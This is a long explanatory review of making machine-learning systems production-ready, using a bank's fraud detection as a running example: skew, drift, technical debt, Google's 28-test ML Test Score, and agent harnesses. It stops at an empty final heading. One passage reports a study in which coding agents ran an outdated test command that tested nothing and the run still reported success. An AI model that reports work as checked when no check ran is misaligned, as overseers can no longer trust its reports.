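# Production readiness of machine-learning systems: testing, monitoring, rollback and fallback, from predictive models to agents

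## How a machine-learning model is put into service

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that gets its behaviour from examples. To stop card fraud, a programmer can write a rule, such as one that denies internet payments to unsecured websites. A data scientist instead gives a training program millions of past payments, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and the program adjusts the function until its outputs fit the labels. The model must then run inside larger software and answer requests from real customers, while customers and fraudsters change their habits. Production readiness is how well prepared a system is for that work: whether its owners have tested it, will notice when it goes wrong, and can withdraw and replace it.

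Card fraud is a good running example because *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) gives a fairly detailed account of detection, based on the system that the researchers' industrial partner uses every day. The terminal first checks such things as the PIN and the balance. The payment request then goes through blocking rules that investigators write by hand, and the system authorises it if it passes. Hand-written scoring rules and the model then assess the authorised payments, and the model gives each one a probability of fraud. The riskiest payments become alerts. Investigators telephone the cardholders, decide whether each alert is a real fraud and block the card if it is. They can check only a few alerts a day, so the model is useful only if it puts real frauds at the top of a short list.

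### From logged payments to late labels

A pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains a model, checks it and puts it into service. A fraud model's pipeline starts with logs of past payments, and it can go wrong at that first step without any error message. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice, describes a team that copied a pipeline from one part of the Google Plus social network to another. The original pipeline discarded older posts because its job was to rank fresh ones. Older posts mattered in the new product, but the copy still discarded them. A fraud team could make the same mistake by copying a pipeline that keeps only large payments, and training would run normally on data missing the small ones.

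The pipeline uses the logs to compute features, the input values that the model uses to make a prediction. For fraud, these include the customer's average weekly spending, the number of payments in the same shop and the location of the last purchase. During training, a program computes them from stored history. During serving, when the trained model answers live requests, separate and faster code often does the same job. If the two programs compute different values for the same feature, the system has training/serving skew. Felipe Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the bank Nubank, gives the example of a feature that counts a customer's purchases over the last 30 days in training but, because of a coding mistake, over the last 15 days in live use. Nothing crashes, because the 15-day count is still a valid number, but it makes the customer look less active to the model than they are.

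Training also needs labels, the correct answers for past examples. Some come from investigators' phone calls and some from cardholders who dispute a charge. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that the system counts a payment as genuine once enough days have passed without a complaint, and most labels are assigned this way. A fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed therefore enters the training data as a genuine payment. The system usually retrains its model at the end of each day, so the error can repeatedly affect new versions.

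Teams test a model on stored examples before releasing it, a step called offline evaluation. Zinkevich advises testing on later data than the model trained on (train up to January 5th, test from January 6th), since this is closer to live use. A good average can hide poor results for some groups. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which overall accuracy rises by 1% while accuracy for one country drops by 50%, and notes that such problems often come from missing or late training data. Averages are even less informative for fraud. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that labels every payment genuine is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to measure how many frauds turn up among the few payments or cards that investigators have time to check.

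The team then copies the model to the servers, often giving it a small share of live traffic first (a canary release). Some faults are obvious at this point. For example, an old serving program may fail to load the new model because it lacks an operation the model needs. A fault that is harder to notice is a nightly job that stops delivering new models. The servers keep using the last model they received, even after a month, and the answers look the same as before. Breck and colleagues call such a model stale and recommend an alert based on its age.

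A recently trained model can still rely on stale inputs. Google's app store, Play, once used a data table that nobody had updated for six months. According to Zinkevich, refreshing the table alone raised the app install rate by 2%. In the fraud system, the equivalent might be a list of risky merchants with no additions since the spring. The model's scores would still look plausible, but it would miss a little more fraud each week.

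The labels for live predictions arrive last, sometimes months later. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the moment the card was blocked in a real system. Investigators and banks had stopped only 1% of compromised cards within an hour and 30% within a day; most took up to a week or ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a much longer delay for fraud labels, 30 to 180 days. These figures probably describe different events. A payment is labelled fraudulent when somebody confirms the fraud, but it is labelled genuine only if nobody complains within a waiting period that the bank chooses. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reports that payment systems commonly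 wait 120 days or more when they evaluate fraud models. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. During this period, the team cannot compute the model's accuracy on recent payments, and a dashboard may show healthy figures from before a failure began.

The labels that arrive early are also an unrepresentative sample. Investigators call about payments that the system has scored as risky, so a fraud with a low score prompts no call. If the system denies a payment, its label may never arrive. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts*, describe the same problem in lending, where the outcome is known only for applicants whom the lender accepted. For spam filters, Zinkevich suggests letting 1% of traffic through unfiltered to get clean labels, which lowers a filter's blocking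 rate from 75% to no less than 74%. A bank that did the same would lose money to the fraud it let through.

### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

An ordinary software test compares a program's output for a given input with the answer that a specification requires. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) contrasts a function that computes tax deductions, for which the tax code defines the right result, with one that transcribes speech from an audio file. The transcription function has a clear purpose, but no specification defines which outputs are good enough. Fraud detection has the same difficulty. Nobody can specify the correct score for a €60 payment at two in the morning in a town the cardholder has never visited. The bank trains a model because nobody can write a rule that gives the correct score for every payment.

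Testers call the lack of a known right answer the oracle problem, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists it among the reasons why traditional testing falls short for learned components. The training data is another reason. Breck and colleagues compare training to compilation, which turns source code into a working program, except that in training the source is both code and data. A change in the data can alter the system's behaviour even if the code stays the same, and tests that check only the code will still pass.

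As Kästner points out, complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. Much of the fraud pipeline is also ordinary code. "Count the purchases of the last 30 days" is a good specification, and a test of that function would have caught the 15-day mistake. Even the model allows some checks without a known answer. In metamorphic testing, a tester checks that two outputs stand in the right relation, for instance that the score stays the same when the merchant's name is written in capital letters. But no test before release can cover every payment that customers will make, or next year's frauds. For roughly this reason, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, treat monitoring as an extension of testing into live use.

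### Drift and the faults that resemble it

Let X stand for the features of a payment and Y for its label. P(X) then describes how often each kind of payment occurs, and P(Y) gives the shares of fraudulent and genuine payments. P(Y|X) is the probability of fraud given the features, which is the thing the model tries to estimate. Drift is a change in any of these over time, and Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, follow earlier work in separating its forms:

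- Covariate drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. In December customers buy more online, but any given kind of payment is as risky as it was in November.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y). A large theft of card numbers raises fraud from one payment in 1,000 to one in 200.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Thieves learn to imitate a weekly supermarket shop, and payments that used to be safe no longer are.

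The forms overlap because P(Y) is the sum, over all kinds of payment x, of P(Y|X=x) × P(X=x), so the share of fraud cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) also changes. Label shift still deserves its own name because it can change common measures of quality even when the model is no better or worse at telling fraud from genuine payments. Suppose a model flags 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. Among 100,000 payments with 100 frauds, it flags 80 frauds and 999 genuine payments, so about 7% of its flags are correct. With 500 frauds, it flags 400 frauds and 995 genuine payments, so about 29% are correct. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor the share of frauds caught (recall) and the share of genuine payments left alone (specificity). Neither depends on how common fraud is, provided that the payments within each class look as they did before.

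A team can see a change in P(X), the distribution of the features, as soon as it happens, because it has the features. A change in P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the features, may show up only in the labels. In a test on about 590,000 transactions, Solozobov found that checks made without labels missed concept drift entirely when P(X) stayed the same.

Data corruption can look like drift but calls for the opposite response. Suppose an upstream software update causes amounts to arrive in cents instead of euros. P(X) shifts enormously, though customers are spending as before. Sadeghian and colleagues class this as a fault, not drift, because the relation the model should learn has not changed, and adapting to the new numbers would be "an error rather than a repair". Retraining is often a sensible response to concept drift, but retraining on corrupted data teaches the model the fault.

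Skew, in the narrow sense, means that training and live code compute a feature differently. It can be present from the first day, without anything changing over time. Zinkevich uses the word more broadly, for any gap between performance in training and in serving, including gaps caused by changing data or by feedback between the model and its own results. The narrower meaning is more useful for diagnosis because it separates a bug from a change in the world.

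A regression is a loss of quality or speed caused by a change to the system, such as a new model or a new version of a software library. Nguyen and colleagues put the limit for a fraud check during payment at about a hundred milliseconds, so a more accurate model that takes twice that long would be a regression there, though it might be fine for scoring payments that have already gone through. Because the team's own change caused the regression, returning to the previous model or configuration (a rollback) can often fix it. A rollback is less likely to help against drift, because the previous model is usually even older.

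### When the system freezes accounts and sends emails

So far the model has produced a number and a person has decided what to do about it. Now suppose the bank gives the investigators' job to a language model. It reads each alert, looks up the customer's recent payments, freezes the account if the evidence seems strong and emails the customer to explain. This system is an agent, meaning that a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Each request from the model to a tool, such as to freeze an account, is a tool call. The language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its prompts, memory, tools and permissions, and executes its tool calls. A cautious bank might set up the harness so that the agent can freeze accounts but not close them.

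The freeze and the email are external effects, meaning changes that the agent makes outside its own state. If the bank finds a fault in a new model the next morning, rolling back the model will improve the handling of new alerts, but the accounts it froze overnight will stay frozen until somebody finds and releases them, and nobody can unsend the emails. A fallback, which is whatever the system does when the model can't be relied on (here, sending alerts to human investigators again), doesn't undo these effects either.

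Predicting and acting overlap somewhat, since the old system's blocking rules already denied payments without human approval. But a rule makes one fixed decision about one payment, while an agent chooses each step based on the previous one. If the agent misreads the payment history at the start, both the freeze and the email will result from that error.

Agents are also harder to test. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can lead to different responses that are equally acceptable. One run might freeze the account and then email the customer, while another might email first and freeze the account only if the customer doesn't reply. The bank may accept either, so a test has to pass both and still fail a run that freezes the wrong account. Later confirmation that the payment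 was fraudulent doesn't settle whether the agent did well, because it may still have emailed the wrong person.

The evidence on how to manage such systems is uneven. Engineers' accounts describe failures at large companies and the responses to them, but usually include no comparison to show whether the responses helped. Statistical theory can establish what no monitor could detect under stated assumptions. Controlled experiments compare policies, though on simpler data than a live business produces. Interviews and surveys record what teams say they do. Incident reports show how real systems failed after passing their tests, but they cover only failures that someone noticed and chose to publish.

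## Engineering experience: why machine-learning systems are costly to maintain

Engineers often describe the cost of maintaining software as a debt. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building software to manage short-term securities, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping a first version of code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. Until they do, the extra time they spend working with not-quite-right code is the interest. Technical debt now means the later cost of shortcuts taken in building or changing a system.

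Google engineers applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), and at greater length in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They argue that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain, because they have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus others caused by how data, models and neighbouring systems affect each other. The later paper calls the debt hidden because programmers can't find these extra problems just by reading the code.

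### Changes that spread

Engineers usually divide software into parts with clear boundaries so that they can change one part without rechecking the others. A model blurs these boundaries because it mixes all its inputs together. If a bank improves the location data for its fraud model, the retrained model may rely more on location and less on the time of day, so its score can change even for payments whose location was already correct. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Adding or removing a feature, adjusting a learning setting or selecting different training data can have the same effect.

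One remedy is to measure how predictions change for each country or type of customer, which makes side effects easier to notice. Another is to split the problem among separate models and combine their answers in an ensemble. But many ensembles work well because their members make different mistakes, so improving one member can make the ensemble worse.

Suppose a bank has three fraud classifiers. Each is right about 80% of payments, their errors are independent, and the bank follows the majority. The vote is right if all three classifiers are right or exactly two are:

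0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote is therefore 89.6% accurate. The teams behind the classifiers then all add the same list of risky merchants. Each classifier improves to 85%, but all three now make their errors on the same payments, so the vote can't correct them. Its accuracy falls to 85%, although each team's tests show a gain of five percentage points. If the errors had been independent, the vote's accuracy would have risen to 93.9%. Complete overlap is an extreme case, but partial overlap can also cancel the gain. If the classifiers give identical answers on half of the payments and err independently on the rest, with 85% accuracy on both halves, the vote is 89.5% accurate. The bank therefore has to test the vote as well as the three classifiers.

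In a correction cascade, a team creates a similar dependence on purpose. Say the bank has a model for shop payments and needs one for online payments. The quick solution is to train a small second model that corrects the first model's score, and perhaps later a third that corrects the second for a new country. Each correction fits the errors of the model beneath it, so improving the first model can make the final scores worse. Eventually the team may be unable to improve any one model without making the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend giving the original model features that distinguish the cases, such as whether a payment is online, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

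Other teams may also depend on a model without telling its owners. If the bank writes fraud scores to a shared log, the lending team might start using them to set credit limits. A new fraud model that gives slightly higher scores could then lower some customers' credit limits, and the fraud team might never hear about it. The paper's term for a team like this is an "undeclared consumer". The remedy is to restrict access or require a formal service agreement, so that the model's owners know who uses its output.

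### Unreliable inputs and feedback loops

Compilers and similar tools can list the other code that a program depends on. Tools that list data dependencies were much rarer in 2015. Sculley and colleagues recommend building them and annotating every data source and feature so that a program can check the dependencies.

An input is unstable if its behaviour changes over time, often because another team owns it or another model produces it. Even correcting an input can make a model's predictions worse. If a merchant-risk rating has always been too high, the fraud model has been trained to offset the error, and it will keep doing so after somebody fixes the rating. A team can guard against such changes by using a frozen copy of the input and switching to a new version only after testing it. But the copy may become stale, like the neglected table in Google's app store, and somebody has to maintain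 several versions.

Some input features contribute so little that the team could remove them without loss. Newer features may have made an old one redundant, or a team in a hurry may have added a group of features after testing them only together. Other features improved accuracy too little to justify the added complexity. A feature may also be merely correlated with the real cause of an outcome, and the model can then fail when the correlation changes.

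Sculley and colleagues illustrate the danger of such inputs with an imaginary company that changes its product numbers. To ease the transition, its engineers keep both the old and new numbers as features. Products launched after the change have only new numbers, but older products can have both, and the model still relies on the old numbers for some of them. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The deletion seems harmless, but the model loses an input it was using. They propose regularly evaluating the model with one feature left out at a time and removing features that make no difference. Two features that duplicate each other will both look unnecessary in this test, so the team should remove one and test again before removing the other.

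A model can also influence which examples it is later trained on. This direct feedback loop occurs, for example, when investigators check only the payments that the fraud model has scored as risky. To limit this effect, the team can add some randomness to the selection or keep part of the data free of the model's influence. For example, Zinkevich suggests letting 1% of email bypass the spam filter.

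Hidden feedback loops connect two systems through the outside world. If one system selects the products on a web page and another selects the reviews, a change in the products can affect which reviews people click on, and therefore what the second system learns. The systems may belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's stock-market model could alter the trades made by another firm's model. Sculley and colleagues give no specific remedy for hidden loops, and it's hard to see what the two firms could do, since neither can inspect the other's model.

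### The code around the model

Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature machine-learning system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Because glue code is written around the quirks of one package, trying a different one can take a lot of work. To avoid this, a team can put packages behind a common interface, so that much of the supporting code is reusable, or write a simpler program of its own.

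In data preparation, glue code can grow into what the paper calls a pipeline jungle. Each new data source adds another join or sampling step, often with an intermediate file, until engineers need expensive tests of the entire pipeline to find out whether it works. The remedy is to redesign data collection and feature computation as a whole, a large investment that the engineers expect to cut running costs and speed up later work. They also suspect that jungles grow where researchers write packages and hand them to engineers, and recommend putting the two groups on the same team.

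Experiments also leave code behind. The easiest way to try an idea is often to add an optional branch to the live program. Ten such branches, each on or off, allow 1,024 combinations, far more than most teams will test. The paper gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Teams should review these branches from time to time and delete the ones they no longer use.

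Configuration debt builds up in the settings that control this code. A mature system can have more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and many of those lines record exceptions. The logs for one feature may be wrong for four days in September, while another feature may have no data before October. Engineers often treat these settings as an afterthought. Sculley and colleagues recommend reviewing settings as carefully as code and writing each new configuration as a small change from the previous one. Automatic checks can confirm basic facts, such as the number of features, and find settings that have no effect.

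All of this experience comes from one company. The engineers explain how each kind of debt arises, but they don't report how often it occurred at Google, what it cost or how much the remedies saved. Even the 5% figure is a rough illustration. They acknowledge that technical debt has no "strict metric" and that a team may work quickly for a long time before the debt's effects appear. They suggest questions a team can ask itself, such as how quickly a new member can get up to speed. Google engineers later turned some of the advice into a checklist of 28 tests.

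### Counting the debts that programmers admit

Researchers have since looked for technical debt in public code. Most count "self-admitted technical debt", meaning shortcuts that programmers acknowledge in comments, often marked "TODO" or "HACK". A program finds likely comments, and the researchers classify a sample by hand.

OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, found 68,820 code comments in which developers admitted technical debt, across 2,641 machine-learning projects. They classified 856 of them, partly with categories from the Google papers, and found examples of glue code and eroded boundaries. The largest group of debts specific to machine learning, at 30.58%, was "data dependency". This group mostly covers unfinished work on processing and storing data, with comments such as "TODO: normalize true states", so it provides little support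 for the warnings about unstable inputs that another team might change.

In the same study, OBrien and colleagues looked at the code changes that removed these comments, which give a rough indication of how much work repaying the debts takes. Debts involving poor boundaries between parts of a program took larger edits than debts involving data or settings. The larger edits also came sooner, so the results may partly reflect which problems the programmers thought most urgent.

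Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, tested whether the debts described at Google were common elsewhere. They compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 others, using code from 2021. Configuration debt made up 12.3% of the comments they could classify. One programmer wrote, "300 iterations seems good enough but you can certainly train longer".

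Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, repeated the comparison with code from 2025 and added projects built around language models. They used 159 projects of each type and drew the machine-learning ones from the earlier study. The two studies found these shares of comments admitting debt:

| Type of project | Code from 2021 | Code from 2025 |
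|---|---|---|
| Language model | not included | 3.95% |
| Other machine learning | 1.87% | 4.10% |
| No machine learning | 0.93% | 3.23% |

Machine-learning projects had twice the share of other software in the first study but only 1.27 times in the second, and even that smaller gap is doubtful. When Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 of the language-model comments by hand, 44% did not admit any debt. They did not check comments from the other two types of project, so different error rates could explain the gap, which is less than one percentage point. The language-model projects were also younger, since all began after November 2022.

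In their data, programmers eventually removed about half of all admitted debts, but they removed the first one in a file less than 5% of the time, whatever the type of project. This suggests that early shortcuts tend to stay, although young projects have had less time to fix them.

Programmers also can't admit a debt they don't know about. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that without a specification or an evaluation, developers get no signal when a prompt becomes worse. The same limit applies to some of the debts described at Google. A fraud team can leave a comment about an untested setting, but it can't comment on a lending team's unauthorized use of its scores unless it knows about that use. Comment counts are therefore least informative about undeclared consumers and hidden feedback loops.

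### Prompts, suppliers and harnesses

A team that builds on a supplier's language model may do no training, but it still has to maintain prompts, settings and the code that connects them. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) classified 998 admitted debts in code that used language-model services. Prompts accounted for 66 of them, settings such as the randomness of the output for 45, and frameworks for connecting models to applications for 43. Another 21 concerned the price of using the model, and six concerned fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. These five groups make up 18% of the sample, so most of the debts were of more familiar kinds. The code dates from January 2024 or earlier, before many of today's agents existed.

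Configuration debt carries over almost unchanged, as in the comment "TODO: Make max_tokens configurable", where max_tokens limits the length of text. Unstable inputs become a bigger problem because another company now controls the model. If a team has adjusted its prompts to one version's quirks, even a better version can disrupt them, just as a corrected risk rating can disrupt a fraud model. Aljohani and Do note that developers have to keep adjusting prompts when models change. The old remedy of freezing a version works only while the supplier still offers that version.

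Selvanayagam and colleagues found signs of this dependence in the 143 language-model comments they could classify. About 6% were workarounds for missing or faulty features in a model or its supporting software, such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". (A tokenizer splits text into the units that a model processes.) About 11% described work that was waiting for an update to someone else's software. These shares are rough. These two new categories and a third, for postponed hardware optimisations, add up to 22.4%, but elsewhere the paper gives the total for new categories as 15%.

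An agent's harness also contains glue code. *Build or Adopt?* (2026) compares a custom harness with a general-purpose one for testing the screens in cars. The general-purpose harness saved work equal to 0.4 of a full-time employee. But at 60 tasks a night it added model-usage costs equal to between 0.06 and 0.39 of an employee, so the net saving could range from almost nothing to about a third of an employee. The paper recommends keeping the tools, instructions and test goals separate from the code that runs the agent, so that the team can replace that code later. This resembles the older remedy for glue code.

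Agents can also create feedback loops without any retraining. Suppose the bank's fraud agent wrongly records in its memory that a customer is suspicious. If it reads that note when the next alert arrives, it treats its earlier mistake as evidence against the customer. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) lists stale memory, unclear rules for writing to memory, and tools without version numbers as signs of debt. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) matches 31 known kinds of debt, including glue code and hidden feedback loops, to agent systems. The mapping is a useful checklist, but it rests on theory and doesn't measure how common these debts are in agents.

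*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "stochastic tax" for the continuing cost of evaluating, monitoring and retrying an agent whose behaviour varies. Interest on technical debt stops when somebody fixes the underlying problem, but some of this cost would remain even in a system with no debt. Better engineering may still reduce it.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured interest of this kind directly. Many software projects contain a file of instructions that coding agents read at the start of every session. Treude and Baltes had earlier flagged possibly outdated code references in such files in 23% of 356 projects. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three real instructions that had become outdated: a test command, the location of some code and a procedure for adding a component. Two models then worked on 22 maintenance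 tasks with each instruction left outdated, corrected or removed, in 732 runs overall.

The agents fixed the bugs in nearly every run, so checking only whether they succeeded would have revealed no problem. But they used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly two more tool calls per run with the outdated command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no extra effort for the other model or the other two instructions, and the agents never used the outdated code location because their tasks didn't require it.

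The outdated command also weakened the agents' checks on their own work. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents often passed its output through a second command that shortened it, and the system then reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the bug fix tested nothing. The agents usually recovered within a few steps, but none of them corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same mistake. Correcting the line removed the wasted work. Deleting it helped less, because Sonnet then needed about as many tool calls to work out how to run the tests as it had with the outdated command.

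## Engineering experience: the ML Test Score and its 28 tests

The ML Test Score is a checklist of 28 tests with a scoring system. Breck and colleagues based it on experience with Google systems such as the one that predicts ad clicks. They thought earlier work on technical debt had described the problems but contained little guidance on fixing them. Each test is a statement that should be true of a healthy machine-learning system. A team checks whether it is true, preferably often and automatically, and fixes the system if it isn't. The checklist leaves out general good software practices, which a team still needs.

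| Data | Model | Infrastructure | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schema records what each feature should look like | Colleagues review every model specification, and a repository stores it | Training twice on the same data gives the same model | The team hears about changes in the systems it depends on |
| Every feature improves predictions | Offline measures track live results | Unit tests cover the model specification | Training and live inputs match the schema |
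| No feature costs more than it is worth | The team has tuned all hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) | An integration test runs the whole pipeline | Training and serving compute the same feature values |
| Features obey the project's rules on permitted data | The team knows how age affects the model's quality | An automatic check approves each model before serving | Models are not too old |
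| The pipeline protects private data | A simpler model does no better | Engineers can follow one example through the model step by step | The model produces no invalid numbers |
| The team can add new features quickly | Quality is good enough on every important slice of the data | Each new model goes through a canary release | Speed and memory use have not got worse |
| Tests cover all the code that computes features | The team has checked whether the model treats groups of people unfairly | The team can quickly return to an earlier model | Prediction quality has not fallen on live data |

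### Tests before release

A schema is a written description of normal data. For the fraud model, it might require every amount to be above zero and every country code to come from a known list. Breck and colleagues give the example of an adult's height, which should be between one and ten feet. A team can start from statistics on its training data, but errors in that data may then look normal, so it can help to write down the expectations first and compare them with the data afterwards. The same schema can also check live inputs. If it includes the usual range of amounts, it would catch a switch from euros to cents. The team has to tune the alert thresholds, since people stop reading alerts that are usually false.

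Errors in the code that defines a model can be slow to find, because training may take days and a fault may appear only at the end. Breck and colleagues found that one quick unit test catches many of them. The test generates random inputs and trains the model on them for a single step of gradient descent, the small adjustment that training repeats many times. If the code feeds 40 features into a model built for 39, the test crashes almost at once. To check that the model can learn, which this test can't show, engineers can run a few more steps and see whether the error falls, or train on a handful of examples until the model memorises them. Breck and colleagues advise against "golden tests", which compare a partly trained model with a stored earlier result. When such a test fails, it gives little idea of the cause, and engineers are tempted to replace the stored result without investigating.

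A pipeline integration test runs every stage in order, from assembling the data to loading the finished model on a server, and checks that the model performs well. It can find faults that tests of single stages miss. Suppose the bank's data team starts writing country codes in lower case. The data program and training both run, but the serving program still sends capitals, so the live model no longer recognises any country. A quick version of the test, with a fraction of the data and a simpler model, can run continuously, while a slower version closer to the real set-up can run less often.

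After training, an automatic check should approve or block the new model before it affects any customer. Quality can fall suddenly or slowly, so Breck and colleagues recommend two comparisons. Suppose the current fraud model catches 80% of the frauds in the stored test data, and the bank blocks any new model that scores more than one percentage point below the previous one. This rule catches a sudden drop. But if each nightly model scores half a point below the one before, every model passes, and the eleventh catches 74.5% of the frauds. A looser second rule, such as a fixed minimum of 75%, would block that model.

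The bank can apply similar rules to slices, which are subsets of the data such as one country or all new customers. Breck and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring that the error in a slice stay below 5% and change by less than 1% from the previous version. Small slices need wider limits. If a slice contains only 200 frauds and the model catches about 80% of them, chance alone typically shifts the measured share by almost three percentage points.

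### Tests on live traffic

Models usually get worse with age, and a staleness curve shows how quickly. In an A/B test, the team sends small random shares of live traffic to models trained yesterday, a month ago and six months ago, and compares the results. If the month-old model does as well as yesterday's, nightly retraining may be unnecessary. The curve also helps the team decide what age should trigger an alert.

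Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, report that the travel company Booking.com ran A/B tests comparing systems that had no retraining schedule with simple, cheap alternatives. In most cases the alternative was no worse, within the margin the test allowed, although the systems had beaten such alternatives when the systems were new. The company now requires regular comparisons of this kind. They cover two of the 28 tests, since they check both whether a model has aged and whether a simpler one would do.

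A test for training/serving skew would catch a mistake that a schema would miss, in which live code counts purchases over 15 days and training code counts them over 30. The schema would miss it because both counts look normal. For the skew test, the serving program saves a sample of live payments, each with an identifier and the feature values it used. The training pipeline then computes the features for the same payments, and another program compares the two sets of values, which should be identical. Breck and colleagues recommend tracking how many features differ and, for each one, how many examples are affected. Here only the purchase count would differ, and only for customers who bought something between 16 and 30 days earlier, which is a strong clue to the cause.

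A simpler version of the skew test compares summary statistics, such as averages and the share of missing values, without matching individual payments. It can miss an error that changes many values but leaves the averages about the same.

To look for prediction bias, the team compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. Of the payments the model gives a 90% probability of fraud, about 90% should turn out to be fraudulent, and the same should hold within each slice. A model that gives every payment the average probability of fraud can pass this test overall, but it is useless because it can't tell one payment from another. Still, a sudden gap between predictions and outcomes is a good sign that something has broken. An ad system can run the test almost immediately, because users soon click or don't. The bank has to wait for its labels or pay people to label a sample of recent payments.

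### The scoring rule

A team gets half a point for each test that it runs by hand, provided it documents and shares the results. It gets a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up its points in each group, where the maximum is seven, and takes the lowest of the four totals:

score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

Suppose the fraud team has 4.5 points for data, 3 for the model, 2.5 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring, where an engineer checks the model's age by hand once a month. Its score is 0.5. If the team then automates the skew test and the check of live inputs against the schema, its monitoring total rises to 2.5, and so does its score. Two extra automated data tests would have raised the data total to 6.5 but left the score at 0.5.

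Breck and colleagues interpret the scores as follows:

| Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | More a research project than a production system |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but possibly serious gaps |
| Above 1, up to 2 | The basics are there, but the system may need more work |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested, though more automation may be possible |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, suitable for mission-critical systems |
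| Above 5 | Exceptional automated testing and monitoring |

The two monitoring tests therefore move the fraud system up two bands. Oddly, a team that ran all 28 tests by hand would get 3.5 points in every group, which is enough to be rated as having strong automated testing even though it had automated none of them.

### Interviews with 36 Google teams

Breck and colleagues used the checklist in structured interviews with 36 teams at Google. No test was in place at more than 80% of the teams, but for most tests, at least half of the teams scored some points.

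Several teams found gaps during the interview. One discovered a thousand-line file of feature code with no tests. Another realised it couldn't tell if its worldwide service was making poor predictions in a single country. A speech team said its system couldn't be biased, because it handled only sound waves. The interviewers asked whether the team had checked how well the system worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and it agreed that it hadn't considered this.

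Some other teams assumed that the larger service supplying their features would notice bad data. Others expected the engineers of a larger system that used their predictions to notice bad ones. Breck and colleagues accept that relying on other systems in this way gives some protection. But a large service may not check for the faults that matter to a small team, and a small system's errors can go unnoticed among the normal variation of a large one.

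Canary releases were common, usually because the team's release software made them easy. One team without such software had tried a canary once and found it so painful that it never wanted to do another. Integration tests were much rarer than most of the other tests, and they often covered serving but not training, which tended to be a loose collection of scripts and manual steps. Gaps in integration testing are a weakness even for teams with good canaries, because a canary reveals a fault long after the engineering decision that caused it.

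The skew test was "perhaps the most important and least implemented". Skew had caused production problems for many teams, but the test is difficult to build. Breck and colleagues suggest building it once, into a shared platform. They scored an imaginary system that followed the standard recommendations of TFX, Google's platform for machine-learning pipelines, and rated it "reasonably tested". They had not yet scored real systems built on TFX.

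*SmartChoices* (Golovin, Donahue and colleagues, 2023) assesses a Google platform of the same name against the checklist. The platform lets programmers replace a hand-written rule, such as one that decides which videos to drop from a cache, with a learned one. It handles training, validation and rollback for all its users, so systems built on it pass most of the 28 tests by design. The tests that remain the users' responsibility all involve generating features. Skew between training and serving also arises in feature generation, although the platform reduces the risk by discouraging separate code for the two. Golovin and colleagues don't calculate a score. They report benefits such as a 9.1% cut, at peak traffic, in the share of requested video data missing from a cache, but they don't compare failures before and after adoption.

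The Google interviews also showed where the checklist fits badly. Teams that used only images or audio thought many of the data tests didn't apply to them. Another team had data too varied for people to label, so it wrote a simple set of rules and trained a model on the rules' output. Human raters preferred the model to the rules, but the checklist has no test for the quality of such rules.

### Does a higher score mean fewer failures?

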